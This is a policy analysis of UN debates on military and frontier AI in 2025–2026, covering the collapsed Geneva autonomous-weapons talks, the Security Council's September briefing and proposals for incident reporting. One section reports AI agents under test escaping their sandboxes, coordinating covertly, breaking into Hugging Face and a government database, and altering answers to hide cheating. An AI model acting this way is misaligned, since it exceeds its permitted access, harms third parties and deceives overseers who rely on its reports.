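Later that month, ministers and UN officials met in New York at a forum whose sponsors included six governments, the ICRC and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The ministers and officials called for treaty negotiations to begin at the Review Conference, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

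### How the Review Conference lost its treaty

The CCW adopts texts by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text by objecting. Russia did so in Geneva that November.

The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November, but Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

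The most detailed account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly favours a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, records how the wording shrank:

| Time | Proposed mandate | What supporters had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
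| Thursday evening | The same text, with every key part in square brackets, the mark for disputed wording | "Negotiate" and "protocol" now had weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | Any promise of a protocol |
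| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference adopted the final version shortly before 5 a.m. About 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Global Issues, but did not get them.

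The majority had more to lose from a deadlock than Russia did. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, so if the conference ended without a decision, nobody in the CCW would be assigned to work on autonomous weapons. Russia could accept that outcome, but the majority evidently could not, and each concession they made to avoid it became the starting point for the next objection.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from both Russia and the US. The two versions are compatible, since Løvold describes both delegations weakening the text earlier in the week but only Russia still opposing the word "negotiate" at the end. The Russian delegation reportedly said it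 had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

A year after telling the Council to leave military AI to the Geneva talks and other forums, Russia stopped those talks from becoming negotiations. It has never refused to discuss the matter in Geneva, but it has refused to negotiate new law there.

AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which sounds better than the collapse that other reports announced. The Geneva mandate is to "elaborate" an "instrument". The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly used it in 2019, in a resolution that Russia sponsored, to start work on what became the UN convention on cybercrime. But that resolution specified a convention, while an "instrument" could be a declaration. The parties could still turn it into a binding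 protocol if none of them, including Russia and the US, objected.

Guterres's deadline will therefore pass unmet at the end of December, when his own term also ends.

### Where supporters could go next

Supporters could stay in the CCW until 2028. This would keep Russia, the US, China and Israel in the talks, and Russia might change its position. It would also mean two more years of talks under the consensus rule that let opponents block them, while armies buy and use the weapons.

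Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could instead take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference in March 2013, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. But that text was already finished, while supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have a weakened set of elements and would have to write most of the treaty in New York.

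A group of willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as others did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a group can decide who takes part and how it votes. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to look outside the CCW, though he does not say which of these routes they should take.

The votes for the Assembly's resolutions overstate support for moving the negotiations out of Geneva, because the resolutions endorsed the CCW talks and a government could vote for them while opposing a rival negotiation. China, which abstained on resolution 80/57, has not committed itself to moving the negotiations. The US, Russia and China have all stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and they would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

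Supporters can reply that a strong treaty without these countries might still discourage suppliers and give others a standard for judging the countries that stay out, though it would not protect anyone from a non-member's weapons. But the usual reason for accepting the CCW's weak texts was that the eventual result would bind the major military powers. After November 2026, there is little sign that those powers intend to be bound.

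### A panel and a dialogue for civilian AI

The Assembly had more success when it excluded military uses of AI. In August 2025, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain, it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution set the terms for two bodies that world leaders had promised a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from around the world. Guterres recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them early in 2026. The members choose two co-chairs, who must include one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The panel's job is to report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, using scientific evidence, in a way that is useful to governments but doesn't tell them what policy to adopt.

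Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners use the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to exchange experience and look for ways to cooperate, particularly on using AI for development. Guterres launched the dialogue in New York in September 2025, saying that every country would have a seat at the table.

Both mandates cover only non-military AI. Bruun and colleagues describe this as a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI. The separation probably made the resolution easier to adopt, because governments did not have to worry that the 40 scientists would examine their weapons.

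The line between civilian and military AI depends on a system's use rather than its abilities, which makes general-purpose models hard to classify. The panel could assess whether a commercial chatbot helps people make biological weapons, or whether developers might lose control of a civilian system. These risks are close to the red lines that Guatemala suggested to the Council. If an army used the same model to choose targets, the matter would pass to the First Committee, or to the CCW once the system attacked on its own. Frontier AI can threaten peace while remaining civilian, and the panel can study that danger, but it has no mandate to study military uses.

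Even the civilian track became contentious in November 2026. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The US and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, reports the approval of a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue, which is almost certainly the same text.

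European governments had accepted both bodies the year before, so they were probably objecting to the draft's wording or to Russia's sponsorship. The draft suits Russia's position because it strengthens the UN bodies that cannot consider military AI and gives Russia one more forum to cite when someone proposes that the Council take up the subject.

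## Frontier AI and a new expert group: the Council in 2026

In September 2026, two months before that vote, France, as Council president, held a briefing on the dangers of frontier AI. By then, two research groups had concluded that the Council was badly equipped to follow the technology, and AI systems being tested at one American company had broken into the computers of another.

### What the Council lacked

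Security Council Report concluded in March 2026 that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose" and that technology was changing faster than the Council's ways of working. Security Council Report wanted members to take up technology more regularly, mainly within the conflicts and topics already on their agenda. It also warned them not to wait for a disaster. Some dangers become fully visible only once a system is in wide use, when they may be harder to contain.

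It proposed an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which would keep members' attention on the subject between debates and bring it into their work on particular countries. It also suggested steps that governments could take without waiting for the permanent members to agree:

- Council members could make voluntary commitments to keep returning to technology, as some of them did on climate in 2023.
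- States outside the Council could work through groups of friends, which are loose coalitions that promote a subject at the UN.
- When members cannot get a formal meeting on a serious cyber incident, they could raise it under the Council's existing working methods.
- Companies, researchers and campaigners could join a working group to share information and analysis.

Voluntary commitments could partly replace the annual briefing that Switzerland failed to obtain in 2024. If several members promised to hold a meeting on technology during their presidencies, the Council would return to the subject even without a mandate. But elected members could keep that promise only during their two-year terms.

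On 9 September, New York University's Center on International Cooperation reached a similar verdict in *Aware but Unwired*, which identifies five gaps. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, and it considers AI in some country files but not others. It struggles to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. Its members have not worked out when a use of AI becomes a threat to the peace under Article 39, and they have been slow to use AI in the Council's work.

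According to the Center, these gaps exist because the Council usually handles threats in which a government or armed group does something that others can see and attribute. AI involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can barely observe. The Center thinks that a dedicated subsidiary organ or a new agenda item would require more agreement among the permanent members than exists. This overstates the legal barrier to an agenda item, which nine members can add over a permanent member's objection. But the political judgement is sound, because members would gain little from an item that the US refused to discuss.

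The Center therefore recommends adapting the Council's existing tools. Members could arrange recurring briefings on AI, and the experts who monitor sanctions could look for violations that rely on it. A week before the study came out, members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict at an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting where they can talk with outsiders. The dialogue covered only AI as a tool for the UN, the part of the subject on which members disagree least.

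### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software, with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills inside sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from the outside world. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

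The UN's new scientific panel on AI published details of the attack as the General Assembly opened in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described a swarm of agents that had coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days in its timeline of the attack. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, where programmers share code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

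OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and no government had ordered the attack. American law could deal with it. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

Another case was closer to the Council's business because an American company's system had entered a foreign government's computers. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the French briefing that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

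International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the act of its home state unless officials directed or controlled it. Australia could still have asked whether the US had done enough to prevent harm from its territory. The Council could also investigate such a case under Article 34 of the Charter, whether or not any government was to blame. Two close allies are unlikely to need such an investigation. If the same agent had entered a Chinese or Russian ministry's database, officials might well have taken it for American espionage, and a denial from Washington would have been hard to believe.

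### What the witnesses asked for

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the briefing on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, although experts had warned it before that people might lose control of AI. The speakers were Yoshua Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Agents from one of the other two companies had previously attacked Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, all four speakers thought that AI's rapid development brought risks and was hard to regulate.

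Bengio told members that the agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other computers and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He said a person who did the same would have committed crimes. He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but said independent experts had confirmed what the agents did. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Stanciuc quotes him as saying.

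Besides loss of control, Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse and excessive concentration of power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for frontier AI licensing, which would require developers to get official permission for their most capable systems. This was a stronger request than any he had made to the Council a year earlier. It also fits poorly with his new post, because the panel is not supposed to recommend policy.

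Altman said companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that people could align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and how dangerous they are. Like Bengio, he wanted fast and accurate incident reports. He also proposed secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of new weaknesses.

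Amodei's proposals included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier systems and verify what others were doing.

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the company heads as pleading with the UN to control the technology they were building. Xinhua reports more limited requests, for standards, reports and a ban on biological weapons. These would leave companies free to keep developing more capable systems, while Bengio's licence could stop them. The companies would also have much influence over any standards, because they know far more than most governments about testing these systems.

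### How incident reporting could work

Bengio and Altman agreed most clearly on incident reporting, which has a good precedent in nuclear safety. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radioactivity. Five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, with reports to go through the IAEA. A country must report at once what happened, where and when, if radioactive material from an accident has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety.

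Governments agreed so quickly partly because the duty was narrow. The convention does not limit nuclear power or provide for inspections, and reports of accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary.

An AI version would need its own reporting threshold. The July break-in would count under almost any definition, since the agents reached another company's systems. It is less obvious whether a developer should report an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage outside. Such near misses are often the most useful incidents to learn from, but they are also the ones companies have the most reason to keep quiet. Before a government could tell anyone else about an incident, it would also have to pass laws requiring companies to report to it.

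Outsiders can detect a serious nuclear accident, as Sweden did with Chernobyl, but an AI incident may leave traces only in the records of the developer and the victim. The victim may not recognize what they show. Reports of AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of the party responsible than reports of nuclear accidents do.

Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons would add little new law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits such weapons however they are made, and resolution 1540 covers terrorists. But the convention has no inspection system, and in 2001 the US rejected a draft protocol that would have created one. In September 2025, however, President Trump told the General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. A narrow agreement on this may be one of the few that his administration would consider.

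### France's case for the Council

France justified discussing AI safety in the Council by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in cyber security, biology and chemistry. The Council already deals with the spread of chemical and biological weapons, so on this view it can also deal with AI systems that help people make them.

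The argument's advantage is that it relies on dangers members recognized long ago. It also answers part of Russia's 2023 complaint that nobody had shown a real connection between AI and international peace. But it works best for misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and no terrorist or hostile government was behind the events of July.

There is also a precedent for treating a danger that nobody started on purpose as a threat to international peace and security. In September 2014 the Council unanimously determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat. But Ebola had already killed more than 2,000 people by then, and the governments of the worst affected countries wanted help. The agents in July killed nobody, and the US government did not want the Council's assistance.

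Barrot said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Although he was the Council's president, he addressed this appeal to governments as a whole and did not ask the Council to regulate AI.

### Four answers from the permanent members

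Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier could not be a reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. He had rejected centralised control in 2025, and he still opposed it a year later, despite evidence that American companies had lost control of some of their agents. His wording allows talks that stop short of governance, but it would rule out most of what France wanted. It also gives the US a reason to be suspicious of any regular forum, since that is where such a drift would happen.

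China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says more cautiously that China is "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN. That wording commits China to very little, because oversight could mean inspectors in Chinese data centres or a yearly discussion in New York, and China could support the second while refusing the first.

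The British foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. He thought people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated. His view was close to France's and almost the opposite of that of Kratsios, who in 2025 had treated regulation mainly as a danger to innovation. But governments can do all of this at home, and in Xinhua's report of the speech, he gave the Council no role.

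Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control over AI was the most important way to reduce the risks. He said that each state should decide on these controls itself, and that any dialogue between states must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

### What Russia means by "intergovernmental"

At the UN, "intergovernmental" usually means only that governments do the negotiating, however they reach decisions. The General Assembly is intergovernmental, and a majority there can outvote Russia, as it has repeatedly on military AI.

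The Russian formula adds a consensus requirement, so any government could block an international rule. It also leaves controls on AI to national governments, so there might be few international rules. States could exchange views indefinitely while each regulated AI as it liked.

Fiji had also used the word "intergovernmental" in the Council a year earlier, when it asked for global governance through an intergovernmental process. Fiji and Russia could vote for the same sentence in a resolution and expect opposite things from it. Fiji's request implies common decisions that affect all countries, including those that build frontier AI, while Russia's position lets any government avoid common decisions it dislikes. A mandate for such a process would therefore have to state how the process will reach decisions and whether it may produce rules, or the disagreement will stay hidden until the first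 difficult meeting.

Russia has a fair point about companies. Three of the four people who briefed the Council in September ran American AI businesses, and no government should let such businesses write the rules for their own products. But governments that exclude the companies would know little about the systems they were discussing. The cyber talks already have this problem, since any state can block an outside organisation from taking part.

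For different reasons, neither Russia nor the US wants an international body to decide what a country's developers may build. Either could veto a binding Council decision.

### Conventions and declarations in the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Debate, the annual series of addresses by national leaders. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Several governments used the week to promote plans that would not need the Council.

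Finland and Norway, neither of which had a seat on the Council in 2026, led a declaration in favour of binding oversight of AI. The declaration does not bind anyone, even its signatories, so its supporters would still have to choose between a treaty, national laws and a Council decision. National laws could bind companies soonest, but only companies within each government's reach. Declarations of this kind are most useful for showing which governments might negotiate together later.

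In 2025, Singapore had asked the Council to host exchanges and perhaps coordinate responses to incidents. It now proposed a framework convention, which would move the main work into a treaty.

A framework convention lets governments begin before they agree on the hardest questions. They first sign a treaty with general principles, regular meetings and perhaps a scientific body and a secretariat. Detailed limits come later in protocols, which states join separately. The ozone treaties are a successful example. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they set a timetable for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

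The method worked badly for climate change. The framework convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which required rich countries to cut their emissions, and the US never ratified it. Protecting the ozone layer was easier because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but none has a safer substitute ready that would earn as much money. The US would have little reason to join even the first stage while it regards dialogue itself as a possible path to global governance.

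Türkiye also proposed a convention. Two governments asked for treaties in the same week, which is a sign of interest but could lead to rival texts, as happened in 2018 when the General Assembly set up two competing cyber groups.

Pakistan warned about gatekeeping, in which the countries that already have a technology decide who else may use it. Its own history explains the worry, since it never joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and has spent decades outside the group of suppliers that controls nuclear exports. Rules on frontier AI could divide countries in a similar way if they licensed today's developers and made it harder for new ones to start. A treaty that promised poorer countries access to AI, as the 1968 treaty promised them peaceful nuclear energy, would answer part of the objection. It would also make the limits harder to enforce, because they would have to control access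 to the most capable systems.

### The American and Chinese deal on incidents

The US and China meanwhile made an arrangement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow" deal. According to the Center, governments were working on AI at three levels that week: this bilateral deal, coalitions of like-minded states, and UN processes open to everyone. It thinks the separate efforts might eventually come together in the UN processes.

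Rivals have often found it easier to discuss incidents than limits on their forces. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. They promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not require either side to give up ships, and it served both governments because neither wanted a captain's mistake to start a war.

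An AI incident could be misread in the same way, particularly if an agent entered military or government computers. But a channel is useful only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart.

The deal is also a mixed result for states that want the UN to deal with such incidents. Most leading frontier developers are in the US or China, so an understanding between the two governments could prevent more harm than a resolution that both ignored. But a bilateral deal does not give other countries the same assurance. Australia learned in 2026 that such incidents can affect a third country's computers, and a state in its position would want a right to be told.

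### The technology expert group

The Council's new informal expert group on technology held its first meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues, less than eight months after Security Council Report published its proposal. This was fast compared with the Council's other work on technology.

The Council's existing expert groups suggest what to expect from one on AI. Ten members announced the group on climate. The group on women, peace and security has a firmer basis, because the Council said in a 2015 resolution that it intended to convene it, and UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, acts as its secretariat. A resolution makes a group harder for hostile members to dismiss. But neither group can adopt a decision, order a government to answer questions or spend UN money on an investigation.

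Like the climate group, the new group could meet a few weeks before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate. One example is the mandate for Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan that has come under drone attack. Experts from the members' diplomatic missions could ask the peacekeeping operation's staff which drones the attackers fly, whether the peacekeepers can detect them, and what equipment or training they need. A diplomat could then propose a sentence for the new mandate and explain the reason for it. The expert group itself would decide nothing, but if the Council accepted the sentence, UN staff would have to act on it.

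This would help with two of the gaps that *Aware but Unwired* identifies: the lack of regular technical advice and the uneven treatment of AI in country files. It would do less for the others. Diplomats can discuss who was responsible for an incident and when an AI system threatens the peace under Article 39, but they cannot examine a company's records without permission, and only the Council can make the Article 39 determination.

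Frontier AI is harder to fit into this way of working than drones are. The UN has no mission at data centres in Texas or Hangzhou, so the Council has no mandate there to renew. The experts could invite Bengio's panel to present its findings, or ask a developer to explain an incident. They would learn more if the US and China took part willingly, but either government could limit the discussion by sending junior officials or saying little. The term "technology" is also so broad that drones, hacking and satellite images could fill every meeting, and these topics are less awkward for the governments that host frontier developers.

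An expert group of Council members also gives no permanent place to the small states outside the Council that made many of the requests in 2025, though they can send ideas through a member. Five elected members, Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, were due to leave the Council at the end of December, only six weeks after the group's first meeting. An informal group continues after such a change only if the remaining and incoming members want it to.

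### The November debate and a one-year deadline

Latvia held the Council presidency in November, after France in September and Greece in October. In 2025 Latvia's foreign minister had promised to raise AI as an urgent question of peace and security. On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. States outside the Council can speak in open debates.

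The subject was wider than in September, covering drones, disinformation and peacekeepers' equipment as well as AI. A review of peace operations that Secretary-General António Guterres had published in July had made closing the UN's own technology gap a priority. The debate came just after talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had failed to produce a mandate for a treaty. Guterres repeated that governments should urgently negotiate a treaty.

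Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Secretary-General's speech. He described three dangers: AI on the battlefield, the spread of convincing falsehoods, and a race driven by profit and rivalry between states. He said that connecting AI to nuclear command was a recipe for catastrophe, and argued that parties cannot agree on peace if they cannot agree on what is real. He said the race extended to the energy, water and minerals that data centres need, and that competition for them was already causing tension within and between countries.

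He wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He said companies must be accountable for what they build, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

This was closer to what he had proposed to the Council in 2023, when he supported a new UN body to monitor and govern AI, than to his narrower appeal in December 2024 for a panel and a dialogue. Both now exist, and he told members to use them, but neither has a mandate to write the framework. To negotiate common safeguards, governments would have to give one of them more authority or start a separate process.

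Guterres said that the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, which gives it a reason to monitor developments. He also said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bore the greatest responsibility, a remark addressed chiefly to the US and China, which can act on it with or without a Council meeting.

The day before the debate, Guterres had called for countries to develop the global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework need not be a treaty, and governments could plausibly agree on voluntary standards by November 2027. A binding agreement with independent oversight by then would require the US to reverse the position it took in September. Governments missed Guterres's earlier deadline for banning one class of weapons, which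 had given them more than three years. His successor takes office in January 2027 and will have the rest of the year to press them on the framework.

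## Should the Council host the process? The arguments tested

Governments that want global rules on AI have to choose where to negotiate them, and some would choose the Security Council. Their case is spread over several speeches from September 2025. United Nations transcripts have Estonia's foreign minister calling AI "integral" to the Council's core mandate, and Burundi's crediting the Council with "full legitimacy" to take up the subject. On the last day Canada called the Council "uniquely positioned" to adapt the Charter's principles to the digital environment, according to the United Nations. Put together, the argument has four premises:

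1. AI can threaten international peace and security.
2. Some rules on AI have to bind every state at once.
3. Only the Council can impose such rules without a treaty.
4. The two leading AI powers, the US and China, are permanent members, so the Council's rules would reach the countries that matter most.

### Is AI a threat to the peace?

Hardly anyone denies that AI can threaten peace and security. *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, the United Nations' summary of the debate's first day, reports that speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" whose misuse could threaten humanity's existence.

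Russia and Brazil object to making AI as a whole a matter for the Council. Most AI is civilian, and the term covers everything from translation software to targeting systems. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures against that threat, so a finding about "AI" would put almost no limits on what those measures could cover.

Supporters can reply that the Council need not make such a finding. In 2014 it determined that one outbreak of Ebola threatened peace, without making a finding about viruses in general. It can also use milder language. In 2020 it described the COVID-19 pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace, as Security Council Report points out. That phrase comes from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, and the Council could use it about an AI incident without taking a step towards sanctions.

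The first premise therefore holds for particular incidents and uses, as Brazil accepts, but it gives weaker support to a permanent rule against something that has not happened yet. The Council wrote general laws in 2001 and 2004 in response to mass murder and to a smuggling network that investigators had just exposed.

### Which rules need every state?

Kenya's minister made the best argument for universal rules. He said that the "patchwork of fragmented norms" creates dangerous vulnerabilities, and he wanted a global architecture to prevent a "digital wild west". Resolution 1540 was based on the same reasoning, since smugglers had moved their work to wherever the law was weakest. An AI company could likewise move to a country without rules, and anyone can run a downloaded model anywhere.

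The objection is that very few countries can train frontier AI, so a limit on training would work if those few accepted it, and waiting for the rest would only delay it. The US and China made their arrangement on incidents without needing 191 other governments to agree.

Each side is right about a different kind of rule. A rule on building frontier systems needs only a handful of states to take part, while a rule on misusing or hosting them needs nearly all. That handful is growing, though. Saudi Arabia told the Council in 2025 that its sovereign wealth fund was building "a global AI infrastructure", and a country with enough advanced chips can host other people's training runs even if it has no leading developer of its own.

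### A power the Council has used narrowly

The third premise is legally correct, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations. There is a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which Lithuania praised in the debate as the first of its kind. But its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether, so it omits most of what the Security Council would deal with.

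Many governments still think the Council should not use its power this way. In the 2024 debate on cyber security, Switzerland said that "it is not for the Council to develop rules of behaviour or agreements", and left that to the Assembly and its expert groups. But according to Security Council Report, at least one state, Mozambique, explicitly suggested that the Council have a role in setting norms on cyber threats. In 2025, the Philippines said that the Council could adopt measures to prevent the exploitation of AI.

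The Council aimed its general laws at terrorists and smugglers, whom no government openly defends. Governments are proud of their frontier AI companies, however, and increasingly depend on them. The Council could legally adopt a rule that treated OpenAI or Alibaba like the Khan network, but doing so would be very difficult politically.

### Two AI powers and five vetoes

The Council includes the US and China, but that does not mean either will agree to anything. Supporters answer that no rule on frontier AI would work without those two anyway. On this view, the veto only formalizes a limit that any treaty or Assembly resolution would also face.

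That answer is sound for the US and China, but three other countries also have a veto in the Council. If the US and China agreed on a limit, Russia could veto it there, although it could not stop them from signing a treaty. The Council is therefore a poor place for the US and China to reach their first agreement. It would be more useful afterwards, for extending an agreement to all other countries, roughly as happened with resolution 1540.

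### The case against

The most serious objection is that the veto protects the states most in need of restraint. The US and China host most frontier developers. Russia and the US use AI in war, as does Israel, which can usually count on an American veto. Binding rules would therefore fall mainly on countries that develop less frontier AI and use less AI in war. Malaysia's and Lithuania's 2025 requests would both face this problem.

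Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, and the country responsible is expected to explain itself. This puts slight pressure on that country, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto. The Council therefore cannot limit how its permanent members use AI unless they consent. Supporters who argue that a rule on non-state actors is better than nothing concede this point.

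The second complaint is that the Council's 15 members would legislate for all 193 UN members. More than 50 of them have never served on the Council, including the Maldives, whose foreign minister warned in 2025 that "if our voices are absent, the rules will not reflect our realities". Kenya wanted developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule takers". Council members could consult widely before voting, as they did in 2004, but they would still make the decision.

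It would be better for the Assembly to write the rules and the Council to make them binding, because all governments would then have negotiated the content. Some would still object, since a country may accept a voluntary standard precisely because it is voluntary.

Developing countries also fear that controls would entrench a technological divide. Under resolution 1540, governments regulate exports of sensitive goods, often by listing them. An AI list might include advanced chips and the parameters of powerful models, and a laboratory in Nairobi would then need a foreign official's permission to obtain them. Algeria told the Council that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Belarus and South Korea both warned of a "silicon curtain". Indonesia said that global governance "must not limit access to AI". The Stimson Center reports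 that Guyana and Somalia spoke of "digital colonialism".

This objection is strong against lists of equipment but weak against a ban on a particular act, which needs no list. It also overlooks existing controls. The US restricts exports of advanced chips without asking the UN, and a narrow list agreed by many governments might be fairer than one the US writes alone. Still, the Council has little to offer in exchange for restraint, while the Assembly's side of the UN has more. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to build poorer countries' skills.

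Others would leave AI governance to national regulators. *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, reports that Council members disagreed over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. Switzerland, which favours international rules, pointed out that each country can already act within existing law.

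The Council can act quickly, as it did when it adopted resolution 1373 in 17 days. But its laws apply to companies only after each government has passed its own law, so the Council cannot be faster than the best national regulators and can only push the slow ones. It is also worse at revising rules, because a regulator can change a technical threshold in weeks, whereas the Council needs nine votes and no veto to amend a resolution. The sponsors of an AI resolution should therefore leave technical thresholds out of it and give it an expiry date. National regulators, however, can do little for a country that suffers from a neighbour's lax rules.

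The last argument is that a second forum could split existing talks. Brazil said in 2023 that "yet another forum" for cyber security would divert scarce resources and make consensus harder, and China has preferred specialist bodies for ransomware. Russia says much the same about AI. Another forum would be a real burden for a small country whose diplomats already have to follow the First Committee, the Geneva weapons talks, the Global Mechanism and the Global Dialogue.

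The argument that a Council process would split existing negotiations is convincing for autonomous weapons, because governments have spent years on a text that a rival negotiation could undo. For frontier AI, there is little existing work to split. Security Council Report notes that no long-standing intergovernmental process deals with what AI means for peace and security, and that Council members have no single body of analysis to rely on. Russia's version of the argument has also been less persuasive since November 2026, when Russia stopped one of the forums it recommends from starting treaty negotiations.

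### Why a small state might want the Council anyway

Singapore's foreign minister told the Council that his country was "a tiny city state" and not a member. Singapore has no veto and would be bound by whatever the 15 members decided, but it still wanted the Council involved. Other small states have several sensible reasons to agree.

One argument for hosting the process in the Council is that it would help protect small states. Trinidad and Tobago said that the dangers of military AI are "magnified" for a small island state, which depends on a predictable order guided by law. Such a country cannot trace a sophisticated attack or threaten to retaliate. But under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member, even one without a seat on the Council, can bring a dispute to it, and the Council can meet within hours.

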